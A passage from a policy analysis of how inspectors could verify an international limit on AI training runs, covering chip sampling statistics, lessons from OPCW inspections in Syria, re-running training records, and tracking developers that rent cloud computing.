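| Two indicators with independent errors | 8 | 5 | 62% |
| Two indicators, the second repeating half of the first one's false alarms | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| One indicator, with concealment that cuts its sensitivity to 30% | 3 | 100 | 3% |

A second indicator helps most if its false readings have different causes from those of the first. Power use and heat are a poor pair, because a factory that uses a lot of electricity also gives off a lot of heat. Power use and chip purchases would be better, since few factories buy thousands of accelerators.

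Hiding a data center under the sea would be difficult for the violator too. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines an undersea training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents. Power and cooling would be manageable, and satellites probably could not detect the heat except in shallow, calm water. Repairs would be the main difficulty. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training a Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, and at the same rate per chip a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Construction would also be conspicuous, because only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay power cables. Teague and colleagues conclude that a violator would more likely build underground or disguise the site as an industrial building.

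Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if an agreement tracked every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, inspectors would need to search for hidden clusters only when the agreement began. They expect this search to be the first part of enforcement to fail as better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a dangerous model, because small clusters look like ordinary buildings. This is a good reason to start tracking chips early, whether or not an agreement follows.

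### What Syria's declaration left out

Syria shows how much inspectors can miss if they visit only declared sites. The OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 chemical weapons production facilities that Syria had declared. But the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reported in May that 19 of the 26 issues the OPCW had raised about the declaration since 2014 remained unresolved. The unresolved issues involve large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that may be undeclared or unverified. Syria had declared 26 locations connected with its chemical weapons, but more than 100 others may have been involved.

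The inspectors had known for years that the declaration was inconsistent, but they could not tell from the inconsistencies where to look. The OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General under Agenda Item 6(C)* (2025) describes 11 years of obstruction by the former government. After that government fell in December 2024, inspectors could interview experts from the weapons program, and the new authorities handed over more than 50,000 pages of documents in January 2026 alone.

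In May 2026, inspectors found dozens of undeclared munitions at several undeclared locations in Syria. Syria added 42 aerial bombs to its declaration, and the OPCW verified their destruction in August, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026). This was the first verified destruction of Syrian chemical munitions since 2014, as the UN's head of disarmament noted in *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* (L'Orient Today). In early November, a team also identified what it believes is equipment for producing or using chemical weapons.

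The search has been slow. Between March 2025 and May 2026, inspectors visited more than 20 locations. At about that pace, the other 80 or so would take more than four years. However, security problems caused some of the delay, and Syrian ministers have since agreed to speed up the work.

An AI inspectorate would have an advantage over the OPCW in Syria, because a cluster of 100,000 chips needs a large power supply and is harder to hide than 42 bombs in a shed. But it could not count on a change of government to give it access to the archives. It would therefore need the right to visit undeclared sites from the start, and enough money to follow up leads for years.

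### Why no state has requested a challenge inspection

The CWC's challenge inspections can reach undeclared sites. The host may learn of a request only 12 hours before the inspectors land, but it can then take up to 108 hours to let them inside the site's perimeter. Inspectors watch the vehicles that leave during this time, but the delay would be long enough to delete a data center's records.

The reasons states have never used the procedure are uncertain. A request is an open accusation, so it could damage relations and invite a request in return. The accuser may also have to reveal what it knows, which would help the suspect find the source. If inspectors arrived too late or went to the wrong building, their report would make the suspect look innocent. The first use would also seem more dramatic the longer the procedure goes unused.

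Governments also have gentler options. According to the OPCW, Ukraine invited its experts for three technical assistance visits, and they confirmed that battlefield samples contained a riot control agent. In February 2026, five European governments sent the director-general their finding that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with a toxin. States have discussed allegations about Sudan under the Executive Council's supervision. The director-general said in March that no one had made a sufficiently substantiated request for further action there, and that the secretariat had no authority to act on its own. These cases are only weak evidence of reluctance, because they mostly concern the use of chemicals rather than a suspicious building that inspectors could search.

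An AI agreement could make such visits more routine by giving each major power a few every year, with no need to state a reason. But a government could use its visits to inspect a rival's most sensitive buildings, so the host would need the right to cover equipment unrelated to AI.

### Automatic triggers

The agreement could also specify which anomalies in the data lead to a visit, so that no government would have to accuse another. For example, it could require a visit whenever a site's measured power exceeded its declared power by a certain factor. The table applies this rule to 200 honest sites, using Epoch AI's figure that 80% of estimates are within a factor of 1.4. It assumes that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and that nobody hides the cooling.

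| Ratio of measured to declared power that triggers a visit | Honest sites flagged out of 200 | Chance of flagging a site that uses twice its declared power |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 20 | 91% |
| 1.7 | 4 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 1 | 50% |

If inspectors could make 100 visits a year, the strictest rule would use a fifth of those visits on honest sites. That may be acceptable, since the visits would also check the sites' declarations. Electricity meters would be more accurate than satellite images and would cause fewer false alarms.

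An automatic rule would be quick and hard for a powerful government to block, but operators could work out from it how much they could hide. The operator of site A could add 30% to its 400,000 H100-equivalents and usually stay below the strictest trigger. The extra 120,000 could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 24 days. A government could also build decoys with large cooling units to use up the inspectors' time. There would also be disputes about who took the measurements and who could change the formula.

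Automatic triggers make most sense at declared sites, where the state has already agreed to visits. The inspectorate could give the operator a few days to explain a gap in the power figures, because extra chips are hard to remove in that time. At undeclared buildings, inspectors who acted on a single indicator would visit about 11 innocent owners for every true case. A better rule would require two indicators with different sources of error. The visit would then go ahead unless a large majority of members voted against it.

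### Intelligence from member states

Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. They do not suggest that an international body should do its own spying, because that would expose states to a new intelligence risk. In their view, third countries could rely on the United States and China to watch each other. This would work less well for sites in countries friendly to both, or for violations that a government preferred to overlook in an ally.

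Good intelligence would greatly reduce the false-alarm problem. A tip might raise the chance that a building hid a cluster from one in 200 to one in five. If the indicator described earlier then flagged the building, the chance that it hid a cluster would be 82%, compared with 8% if the tip was worthless. The value of intelligence therefore depends on the supplier's reliability, which the inspectorate could estimate by recording how each government's tips turned out.

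Iraq shows two risks of involving intelligence services in inspections. Before the 2003 invasion, UN inspectors visited sites that foreign intelligence services had suggested and found no weapons of mass destruction. American newspapers had also reported in 1999 that US intelligence used an earlier UN inspection mission to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. A host that fears such spying has a reason to keep inspectors out even if it is complying.

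Great powers can also object to an inspectorate's conclusions without proof of spying. In June 2026, China told the UN Security Council that some OPCW accountability mechanisms had exceeded their mandates and urged the secretariat to remain impartial, according to Xinhua's *China calls for early resolution of Syrian chemical weapons issue* (2026). China was complaining about investigations rather than intelligence, but an AI inspectorate that visited Chinese buildings mainly on American tips would probably face a similar complaint.

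The inspectorate should accept tips from governments, but it should send a team only when it has supporting evidence that it can check itself, such as a satellite image or a supplier's invoice. The government that supplied a tip should learn no more from the visit than other members do. The host should be able to examine the inspectors' equipment before they enter. Some intelligence agencies would still withhold their best evidence, because inspectors who went straight to a well-hidden building would alert the host to a leak.

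## Sampling accelerators and racks inside a data center

Inspectors inside a declared site must decide how many of its accelerators to check. At ten minutes per chip, checking all the accelerators at a site with 100,000 would take almost 17,000 hours. They can check far fewer, because a handful of missing chips is of little use to a violator. At the rate assumed earlier, even 1,000 H100s would need about eight years to complete a run of 10^26 operations. A random sample can therefore be good enough if it would very probably detect 1,000 missing chips, even if it would almost certainly fail to detect five.

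### How many chips to check

Suppose a site has *N* accelerators and *D* of them are bad, meaning that they are missing or that someone has replaced or altered them. Inspectors draw *n* chips at random. The first bad chip stays out of the sample with probability 1 − *n*/*N*. If it does, the *n* sampled chips are among the other *N* − 1, so the second bad chip stays out with probability 1 − *n*/(*N* − 1), and so on. The chance of finding at least one bad chip is therefore

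1 − (1 − *n*/*N*) × (1 − *n*/(*N* − 1)) × … × (1 − *n*/(*N* − *D* + 1))

The product has *D* factors, which are nearly equal if *D* is small compared with *N*. Replacing each denominator with their average, *N* − (*D* − 1)/2, makes the equation easy to solve. If β is the accepted chance of missing all the bad chips, the sample size is

*n* ≈ (1 − β^(1/*D*)) × (*N* − (*D* − 1)/2)

The table applies this to a site with 100,000 accelerators.

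| Bad chips | Share of the site | Checks for 50% detection | Checks for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 7 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 69 | 298 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 691 | 2,950 |
| 10 | 0.01% | 6,700 | 25,900 |

The sample size depends mainly on the share of bad accelerators and hardly at all on the size of the site. If 1% of a million accelerators were bad, inspectors would still need only about 300 checks.

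Nuclear inspectors use the same method. The IAEA (1982) gives the formula in its *Safeguards Technical Manual* and derives *D* from the amount of material a violator wants. In one example, a fuel plant has 12,000 containers, each holding 20 kg of uranium. A violator who wants 1,500 kg has to empty at least 75 of them, and inspectors who check 470 containers have a 95% chance of finding an empty one. The manual's usual formula omits the correction (*D* − 1)/2, but including it would change this result by only one container. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that the agency's approximate sample sizes are at most three items larger than exact ones in all cases relevant to safeguards.

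The manual also covers a violator who takes a little from each of several stocks. The overall detection probability stays at about 95% if inspectors size the sample for each stock as if the whole theft had come from it. In the manual's example with seven stocks, the chance of missing the theft was between 4.3% and 4.9% for three different ways of splitting it. Similarly, if a violator removed 100 chips from each of ten sites and inspectors made 298 checks at each site, the chance of detection would be only 26% at any one site but 95% overall.

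An inspectorate could therefore treat all declared chips as one population. To detect a loss of 10,000 chips out of 20 million, it would need to check about 6,000 worldwide, or 30 at a site with 100,000 chips. But inspectors would have to visit every site, because larger samples at some sites cannot make up for skipping others. Operators must also be unable to move chips from one site to another between visits.

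### When the bad chips share a few racks

Inspectors who check every chip in a few racks, to avoid walking to 298 scattered chips, can easily miss bad chips that the operator has grouped together. Suppose the 100,000 accelerators fill 1,389 racks of 72, and the operator has put all 1,000 bad chips into 14 racks. Inspectors who checked all 360 chips in five random racks would have only a 5% chance of picking at least one of those 14. With *N* = 1,389 and *D* = 14, the formula gives 267 racks for 95% detection, or 19% of the total.

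A better plan than checking every chip in those racks is to draw 300 racks at random and check one random chip in each. This has about a 97% chance of finding the violation if the bad chips fill 14 racks, and 95% if the operator has scattered them evenly. It takes little more walking than a simple random sample, since 298 chips drawn from the whole building would be in about 268 different racks.

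Inspectors must draw the sample of racks on the spot. A sample of 267 would include only two or three of the 14 bad racks on average, and an operator who saw the list the night before could refill those racks with good chips from elsewhere in the building. Inspectors should not choose racks by eye either, because the operator's staff could steer them toward particular aisles.

### When a check misses a bad chip

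Inspectors may not recognize a fake chip from a quick look. If they recognize a bad chip with probability *q*, they need roughly 1/*q* times as many checks. With 1% of the chips bad, the required sample rises from about 300 to 600 if inspectors recognize half of the bad chips they check, and to 3,000 if they recognize a tenth. Disease surveillance uses the same correction for tests that miss some infections, as in the function *Hypergeometric sample size* in the RSurveillance statistics package.

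Even checking every chip can miss a violation if few chips are bad and the check is unreliable. If 100 chips out of 100,000 were bad and inspectors had only a 2% chance of recognizing each bad one, checking every chip once would have an 87% chance of detecting the violation.

*IMMACULATE* (2026) applies this reasoning to companies that sell answers from language models and might secretly use a cheaper model. If an auditor's test detected only 1% of dishonest answers and the company cheated on 10% of requests, auditing about 3,000 random requests would catch it with 95% probability, even if it handled billions of requests.

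The correction for an unreliable test, which is to make more checks, assumes that misses are independent. If a forged label fools inspectors every time, they will miss all the forgeries however large the sample, and only a different kind of check will help.

### What inspectors check on each chip

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gives three steps for inspecting a chip: confirm its serial number, read its stored records, and look for tampering with the equipment that made those records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) adds checks for fake hardware. The table combines both papers' suggestions.

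| Check | What inspectors do | What could fool them |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Find the chip at its declared position | A replica in the right place |
| Serial number | Compare the number on the chip with the register | Labels moved from another chip |
| Identity | Turn the chip on and have it answer a challenge with its secret key | A key that someone has extracted |
| Seals and casing | Look for broken seals and signs of physical attack | An unusually skilled repair |
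| Firmware (the chip's built-in software) | Confirm that the approved version is running and logging has not been disabled | A backdoor built in by the chipmaker |
| Stored records | Compare traces of past work with the operator's account | A false account that fits the traces |

A recent smuggling case shows why inspectors need to check more than a server's label. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to divert AI servers to China (US Department of Justice, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). The men allegedly filled a warehouse in Southeast Asia with thousands of replica servers after shipping the real ones to China. According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors say that surveillance cameras recorded one of the men and an accomplice using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the replicas,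 and that the replicas later also passed as real in a US government audit. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

One of the three, a contractor, pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Checking more stickers would not have helped, but turning on a single server probably would have. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a first screen and confirming identity with the chip's secret key, which takes longer. Inspectors could check the labels of all 300 sampled chips and the keys of a random subset. But if 1% of the chips were bad and all of those were replicas, inspectors would need to check all 300 keys to keep a 95% chance of detection.

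### Shavit's proposal to look for traces of training

Shavit proposed sampling chips to find out what they had been used for. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and during a large run each chip holds part of them in memory. The chip's firmware would copy these weights at random times and save a hash, a short code that identifies the copy without revealing it. The operator would keep a full record of each training run. Inspectors would collect hashes from a random sample of chips and have the operator show which run produced each one.

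A run is easier to find if it uses more chips. Suppose an owner has 100,000 H100s and completes a run of about 10^25 operations in 30 days, with the chips it uses running at full speed. The run takes about 3,800 chips, or 3.8% of the total. If each chip saves a hash every ten days on average, 95% of those chips will save at least one during the run. A randomly drawn chip therefore has about a 3.6% chance of holding a trace of the run, and inspectors need to sample about 63 chips a month for a 90% chance of detecting it. Shavit's figure is 771 chips a year, falling to 60 a year for a run of 1.3 × 10^26 operations, which would use almost half of the chips.

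Shavit also estimated how many checks would be needed worldwide. Finding a run of 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end, among 10 million chips each three times as fast as an H100, would take about 232,000 checks a year. At 1,000 checks per inspector per year, that would require 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The calculation is still useful because the assumed stock, equivalent to 30 million H100s, is close to the estimate of 32 million for September 2026. With a limit of 10^26 operations, the number of checks would fall to about 23,000 a year.

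These samples would reliably catch only runs that reached twice the limit. A hash saved in the first half of such a run doesn't prove a violation, because the operator could have stopped before exceeding the limit. Inspectors can correct for this by searching for runs half as large, which roughly doubles the sample size.

A more serious obstacle is that the chips must first save the hashes, and Shavit acknowledges that many chips already sold lack the necessary security features. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the mechanisms most needed for a treaty are also the least mature. One of them, a tamper-resistant counter of the operations a chip performs, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Ansari argues that such hardware does not have to be tamper-proof as long as inspectors can detect tampering. Random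 physical checks would be a suitable way to look for it.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a way to sample chips remotely. An auditor would send a challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared run. Inspectors would later check on site that nobody had altered the chips.

### Re-running recorded work

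A hash is useful only if the operator's account of the training run is true. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so Shavit adapted a method called proof of learning. The operator saves copies of the model at intervals, along with the data used between them. Inspectors choose a few of these intervals at random, repeat the training from one saved copy to the next, and compare the result with what the operator recorded.

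The sampling formula also applies to segments of a run's record. Suppose the record of a run of 10^26 operations has 100,000 segments and 1% of them are false. Inspectors would need to repeat 298 segments, or 0.3% of the run, to have a 95% chance of finding a false one. At the rate assumed earlier, a cluster of 1,000 H100s would finish this in about nine days. If only 0.1% of the segments were false, the cluster would need about 85 days. A record that disguised a whole threshold run as other work would be false throughout, so repeating a few segments would expose it unless the operator had designed the record to pass the test.

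Two papers from 2026 describe ways to make such records harder to forge, though both were written mainly for checking scientific results. In *SciCheck* (2026), the researcher first commits to the record by publishing a hash of it. A random number generated afterward, such as one from the next block of a public blockchain, then determines which segments are checked, so the researcher cannot prepare only those segments.

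*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method that takes a quick fingerprint of the model at every training step and replays a few random steps. In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, this slowed training by at most 19%. These tests do not show how well the method would work on much larger frontier models. The practical version assumes that the trainer cannot alter or imitate the program that signs the record, which is a risky assumption if the trainer is a government.

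Accelerators can round numbers differently from one run to the next, so even a correct re-run may not match the original exactly. *Hawkeye* (2026) addresses this by reproducing the rounding behavior of particular chips. Without such a method, inspectors have to accept small differences, and a cheat could try to keep any discrepancies small enough to be accepted.

It is still uncertain whether re-running would work against a state. Researchers have published attacks that fool the original proof-of-learning test, and a government might spend more on a false record than the real run cost. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool partial re-runs as an open problem. Shavit sees one advantage for inspectors, who can keep some of their methods secret because the operator has to commit to a record before learning which tests they will use.

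Re-running also requires computers that both sides trust. Shavit suggests a small cluster with no outside connection. The operator would load its data onto the cluster, and inspectors would learn only whether the record passed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls such infrastructure "a tall order".

### What a sample leaves out

If inspectors sample racks only from the operator's list, they will never select one that the list omits. They can reduce this problem by first counting the racks in the building, then sampling positions on the floor as well as entries on the list. Neither step can detect chips held at an undeclared site.

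A sample also can't show what a chip did if no record survives, since the same chips can do both training and inference. The proposed remedy is to make the operator account for all of its computing time. A site with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours a year, and a run of 10^26 operations needs about 69 million, or 8%. To rule out a prohibited run of that size, verified records would have to cover more than 92% of the chip-hours, including idle time.

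If no available method can provide that assurance, the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require the chips to be turned off, with inspectors or approved equipment continually confirming that they are off. This would be effective but very expensive for the owner, so it would probably be acceptable only for a small share of a country's chips.

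### Swaps, downtime and trade secrets

An operator could move good chips from racks that inspectors have checked to racks they have not yet reached. To prevent this, the inspectors could stop all movement of equipment before drawing the sample and station someone at the doors. They could also announce the selected racks in small batches and put a numbered seal on each chip they have checked. If two sites are close enough for an operator to move chips between them, inspectors should visit both at the same time.

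Speed matters for both security and cost. If a check takes a pair of inspectors ten minutes, two pairs can complete 300 in 25 working hours, which fits within a five-day visit. A sample of 2,950 would take them about six weeks. Shavit assumes a much more cautious rate of 1,000 chips per inspector per year, or about four per working day. At that rate, the same four people would need almost four weeks to check 300 chips. Shavit recommends practice inspections with willing companies, and these would show which rate is more accurate.

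Removing a chip interrupts its work, though reading its serial number need not. In a large training run, one missing chip can stop thousands of others until the operator replaces it. Avellar and Grunewald argue that the burden would be small because data centers already replace failed chips, at a rate of about 0.45% a year in one study of 1,056 units. At that rate, however, a site with 100,000 chips replaces only 450 a year, and removing another 300 would add two thirds to the work. Inspectors should therefore do most checks in place and remove only a few chips. They could also bring spares, as Avellar and Grunewald suggest, or wait for the next pause in a job.

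Operators who don't want foreign inspectors in their buildings could send the sampled chips out. Shavit proposes a neutral inspection site, with storage devices removed before transport. Avellar and Grunewald propose that inspectors name random serial numbers and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby office. The short deadline makes it hard to bring a chip back from another country, but delivery doesn't prove which building the chip came from. Inspectors can also stay outside and direct a staff member who carries a camera, though Avellar and Grunewald warn that an operator could substitute AI-generated video. Unpredictable requests, such as holding up a code or opening a particular server, make the video harder to fake.

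An operator might want to exclude certain racks to protect a new chip design or a secret customer. Exempting even 5% of the racks would leave about 5,000 chips with no chance of selection, and inspectors could learn nothing about them by sampling the rest. A better rule would keep every rack in the draw and let the operator cover cables and neighboring equipment. For the most sensitive racks, the operator could bring the selected chip to a separate room if inspectors watched the rack and the route.

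## Inspecting developers that rent their computing capacity

Inspectors can count every chip in a building without learning who is using them. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI own large data centers, but Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computing capacity from a growing number of suppliers. The table lists major contracts that were public by early December 2026.

| Tenant | Supplier | Size of the deal | Terms |
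|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon | Up to 5 gigawatts | Nearly 1 gigawatt by the end of 2026 |
| Anthropic | Google and Broadcom | 5 gigawatts | From 2027 |
| Anthropic | SpaceX | Over 300 megawatts | All of the Colossus 1 data center |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | $30 billion | Capacity on Microsoft's Azure cloud |
| Anthropic | Fluidstack | $50 billion | Investment in American data centers |
| Anthropic | Nscale | 460 megawatts | Six years |
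| Anthropic | Volta | $10 billion | Six years |
| OpenAI | Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon | At least $665 billion | Over five years |
| OpenAI | TensorWave | 457 megawatts | Six years |
| OpenAI | SB Energy | 10 gigawatts | First 800 megawatts due in 2028 |

The first five rows come from Anthropic's announcement of its SpaceX deal, which also listed its other deals. The Nscale figures are from *Reports* (Kobie, 2026), and the Volta figures are from *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup* (Stanciuc, 2026). *OpenAI史上最大基建布局曝光* (卜) relays The Information's total for OpenAI's three cloud contracts. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) and *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) cover OpenAI's other two deals. Much of this capacity does not exist yet.

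### Why a visit to the building says little

Colossus 1 holds more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. According to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, Elon Musk said that SpaceXAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2 by the time SpaceX leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic. Inspectors could have counted the same number of chips before and after the lease, even though a different company was using them afterward.

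Inspectors also cannot tell the type of work from the type of chip. Anthropic uses more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips both to train its Claude models and to serve them to users. It also trains and runs Claude on Google's and Nvidia's chips (Anthropic, 2026). A visit to one site would therefore show only a small part of what the company does.

The staff of a rented data center keep the chips powered, cooled and connected, but they may never learn what the tenant is computing. The people who know work in the tenant's offices, possibly in another country. At a chemical plant, by contrast, the company that runs the site normally runs the process too, so inspectors can question staff who know what is in the reactors and check the records on the same day. Even a plant that makes a chemical under contract for another firm carries out the reaction itself.

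### What a cloud provider can see

A provider can learn a good deal without reading a customer's data, because it needs records to send bills and keep the machines running.

| Record | Typical pattern when training a large model | Typical pattern when serving users |
|---|---|---|
| Chips reserved | One large connected block for weeks or months | Several blocks, often near the users |
| Power | High and fairly steady, with short pauses | Rises and falls with the users' day |
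| Traffic between chips | Heavy across the whole block | Mostly within small groups of chips |
| Traffic with the outside | Little, apart from occasional large copies | A constant stream of requests and answers |

The provider also knows who signed the contract, who pays and how many hours the customer used. Together, these records should usually be enough to distinguish a conventional training run from a chatbot service if the customer isn't hiding anything.

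Some lawful work makes training and serving hard to tell apart. In reinforcement learning, a model practices by producing huge numbers of answers, so part of its training looks like serving. A company may also run large batches of inference on idle chips at night, which keeps power use steady. A customer could disguise a training run by generating false outside traffic or varying its power use. Baker and colleagues list two relevant problems as unsolved: estimating how much power a declared job should draw, and confirming from the traffic between chips that a cluster ran only that job. Provider records are therefore much better evidence of how much computing a customer used than of what it was for.

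### A run split among three providers

Suppose an agreement limits training runs to 10^26 operations. At the rate assumed earlier, that is about 2.9 million H100-days, where one H100-day is one H100 working for a day. A developer rents from three providers in turn and moves the partly trained model from one to the next.

| Provider | H100s rented | Days | H100-days | Share of the limit | Bill at $2 per H100-hour |
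|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45,000 | 1 to 30 | 1.35 million | 47% | $65 million |
| B | 30,000 | 31 to 60 | 0.9 million | 31% | $43 million |
| C | 25,000 | 61 to 90 | 0.75 million | 26% | $36 million |
| All three | | 1 to 90 | 3 million | 104% | $144 million |

Models are easy to move. One with a trillion parameters, plus the working data needed to resume training, might take up 14 terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can copy in about three hours.

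Each provider sees a customer that stays well below the limit. An inspectorate that combined the three providers' records would see that the customer had used enough computing for a threshold run. It would also see about 14 terabytes leave provider A as the contract ended and a similar amount arrive at provider B, followed by a similar transfer from B to C. These transfers would suggest one continuous run. If the developer had used a different name with each provider, the transfers might be the only visible link between the contracts.

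The total would give inspectors a good reason to ask for the training logs, but it would not prove a violation by itself, because an honest customer could have trained three smaller models.

Providers could report only the customers that used more than 5% of the limit (about 4,800 H100s for a month). A developer that used the whole limit would then need at least 20 providers or 20 false names to stay out of the reports. Because providers compete, they would probably rather send the records to the inspectorate than share them with each other.

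This method works best for finding customers that nobody had thought of as frontier developers. Inspectors would learn little from it about the largest customers. If the chips at Colossus 1 are at least as fast as H100s, Anthropic could complete a run of 10^26 operations there in about 13 days, so its combined records would exceed the limit every month, whether or not it had broken any rule.

Providers are also not always independent sources, because some have financial ties to their customers. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic before their latest deal, in which it added $5 billion and said it might invest up to $20 billion more. OpenAI has invested $1 billion in SB Energy, its future landlord in Ohio. A provider with that much at stake has a reason to overlook a large customer's violation.

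Some future sites may have no cloud provider. Under the terms discussed in June, OpenAI would control the equipment on SB Energy's campus. Anthropic had signed more than ten nonbinding letters of intent to lease over a gigawatt of capacity directly from data center developers, according to 董 in *紧跟OpenAI！Anthropic拟签1吉瓦算力租约，中期目标剑指10吉瓦*. That is far less than it rents from cloud companies. At such sites, the landlord would know how much power the tenant uses but might have no record of its computing.

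### The building, the records or the developer

| Object of inspection | What inspectors can learn | What they miss | How a violator could respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Number and type of chips, power, wiring | The tenant's work, there and elsewhere | Use another site |
| Provider's records | Who rented how many chips, where and when | The purpose of the work, and any chips the developer owns | Use several providers or false names |
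| Developer | Staff knowledge, code, training logs and budgets | Secret teams and projects outside the company | Falsify logs, or move the work to a state laboratory |

When a developer rents its computing capacity, inspectors can check its records against its suppliers' bills, which they can't do when a developer owns its chips. They can compare the bills with the developer's spending on computing, then compare the hours billed with its training and serving logs. The developer should explain any hours that it paid for but did not log.

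The comparison would have to be very accurate for a large developer. With a million H100s, a run of 10^26 operations takes only 0.8% of a year's computing, so even if the logs covered 99% of that computing, the remaining 1% would be enough for such a run. Inspectors would therefore also need to talk to the staff and look at what the company was trying to build.

### Auditors inside the companies

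Choussat and Khoja proposed Whole-Lab Inspection in August 2026. Its main advantage for rented capacity is that auditors would follow a developer's work wherever its chips were. They could see about as much as the developer's own head of information security.

Choussat and Khoja expect this to be easy to set up, because most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of the jobs they run. Auditors could start with the jobs that use the most computing and have AI agents search the rest for possible violations. They could also question employees and work beside them in offices and data centers. With this access, they could check for violations that leave no physical trace, such as letting AI agents work without human supervision for longer than the rules allow.

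A small version of this arrangement already exists. In October 2026, Anthropic said it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have also pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators.

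Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders need such access because some dangers arise long before a company finishes a model. A run that crosses the threshold likewise breaks the limit before anyone outside the company can test the resulting model.

**Secrecy.** Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, partly because information about computing and training is commercially sensitive. An inspectorate would need that information. Anthropic shows it to evaluators it has chosen and can require them to redact some findings, but giving it to officials of a rival government would be a much bigger concession. Choussat and Khoja reply that secrets already leak when employees change jobs, publish research or discuss breakthroughs on internal chat. That is plausible for research ideas but less convincing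 for a company's entire code and correspondence, which an auditor could search quickly but a spy would have to steal piece by piece. Using auditors from neutral countries, who would read the files on machines that cannot copy them, would reduce the risk but not remove it.

**Capture.** Auditors who work inside a company for years may come to share its outlook or depend on its goodwill. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small, has close social ties to AI companies and has only authority that Anthropic can withdraw. METR discloses these ties and says it shares a research center with some AI company staff. Dario Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks cannot dismiss their supervisors.

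The objection about authority is the strongest, but a treaty could largely meet it by making access a legal duty. Rotating auditors among companies would help with social ties. Funding is a harder problem, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund such work, what evaluators may see or how they should report it. Given Gujarat's experience with auditors paid by the factories, the inspectorate should pay the auditors itself.

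A government could move researchers and chips from an inspected company to a secret laboratory. Auditors might notice that senior staff had left or that the company had lost capacity, but they could not follow the staff or chips to the laboratory. Choussat and Khoja rely on chip counts to reveal such a project. They add that a country that refused inspection would struggle to protect its work from theft and sabotage, and that its rival could slow it down with export controls or cyberattacks. These measures could hurt a suspected violator but would not help find one, and a state that expected sabotage would have another reason to hide its laboratory. Whole-Lab Inspection therefore seems promising for companies that both governments know about, but weak against a project that a government wants to conceal.

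### Shell companies, resale and scattered training

Shell customers are cheap to create, and a company's being new is a poor warning sign in this market, since Anthropic signed its $10 billion contract with Volta when that supplier had only just launched. Payments are more likely to expose a shell. In the example of the split run, someone has to pay $144 million within three months, and a provider that traces the payments may find the real customer.

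Resale adds more companies between the chips and the developer using them. An owner can lease a building to a cloud company, which rents chips to a reseller, which rents them to a developer. The owner's records would then name only the cloud company. An agreement could require each company in the chain to identify its customer to the inspectorate, so that the inspectorate can trace the chips to the developer.

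The US government is already worried enough about Chinese companies renting computing capacity abroad to restrict it. A developer can use a foreign site without shipping any chips, so the rental would not appear in customs records. An agreement could cover such rentals by applying to every provider that serves a member's companies, if the host countries agreed.

**Training across many small sites** takes more skill. Small sites are no longer suspicious in themselves. Uko (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* that the two companies were seeking sites of 20 to 30 megawatts because their giant projects were running late. Allowing for servers, networking and cooling, a 25-megawatt site can power roughly 18,000 H100s. Four such sites could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 40 days if they worked together efficiently.

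A developer that splits a training run across rented sites has difficulty keeping the copies of the model synchronized. If each site has to send 2 terabytes of updates after every ten-second training step, it needs a connection of 1.6 terabits per second. Large companies can build such links between their own sites, but for a developer renting from four different companies, building them would be difficult and conspicuous. If the sites exchange updates only once every 500 steps, 3.2 gigabits per second is enough, and that much traffic would attract no attention.

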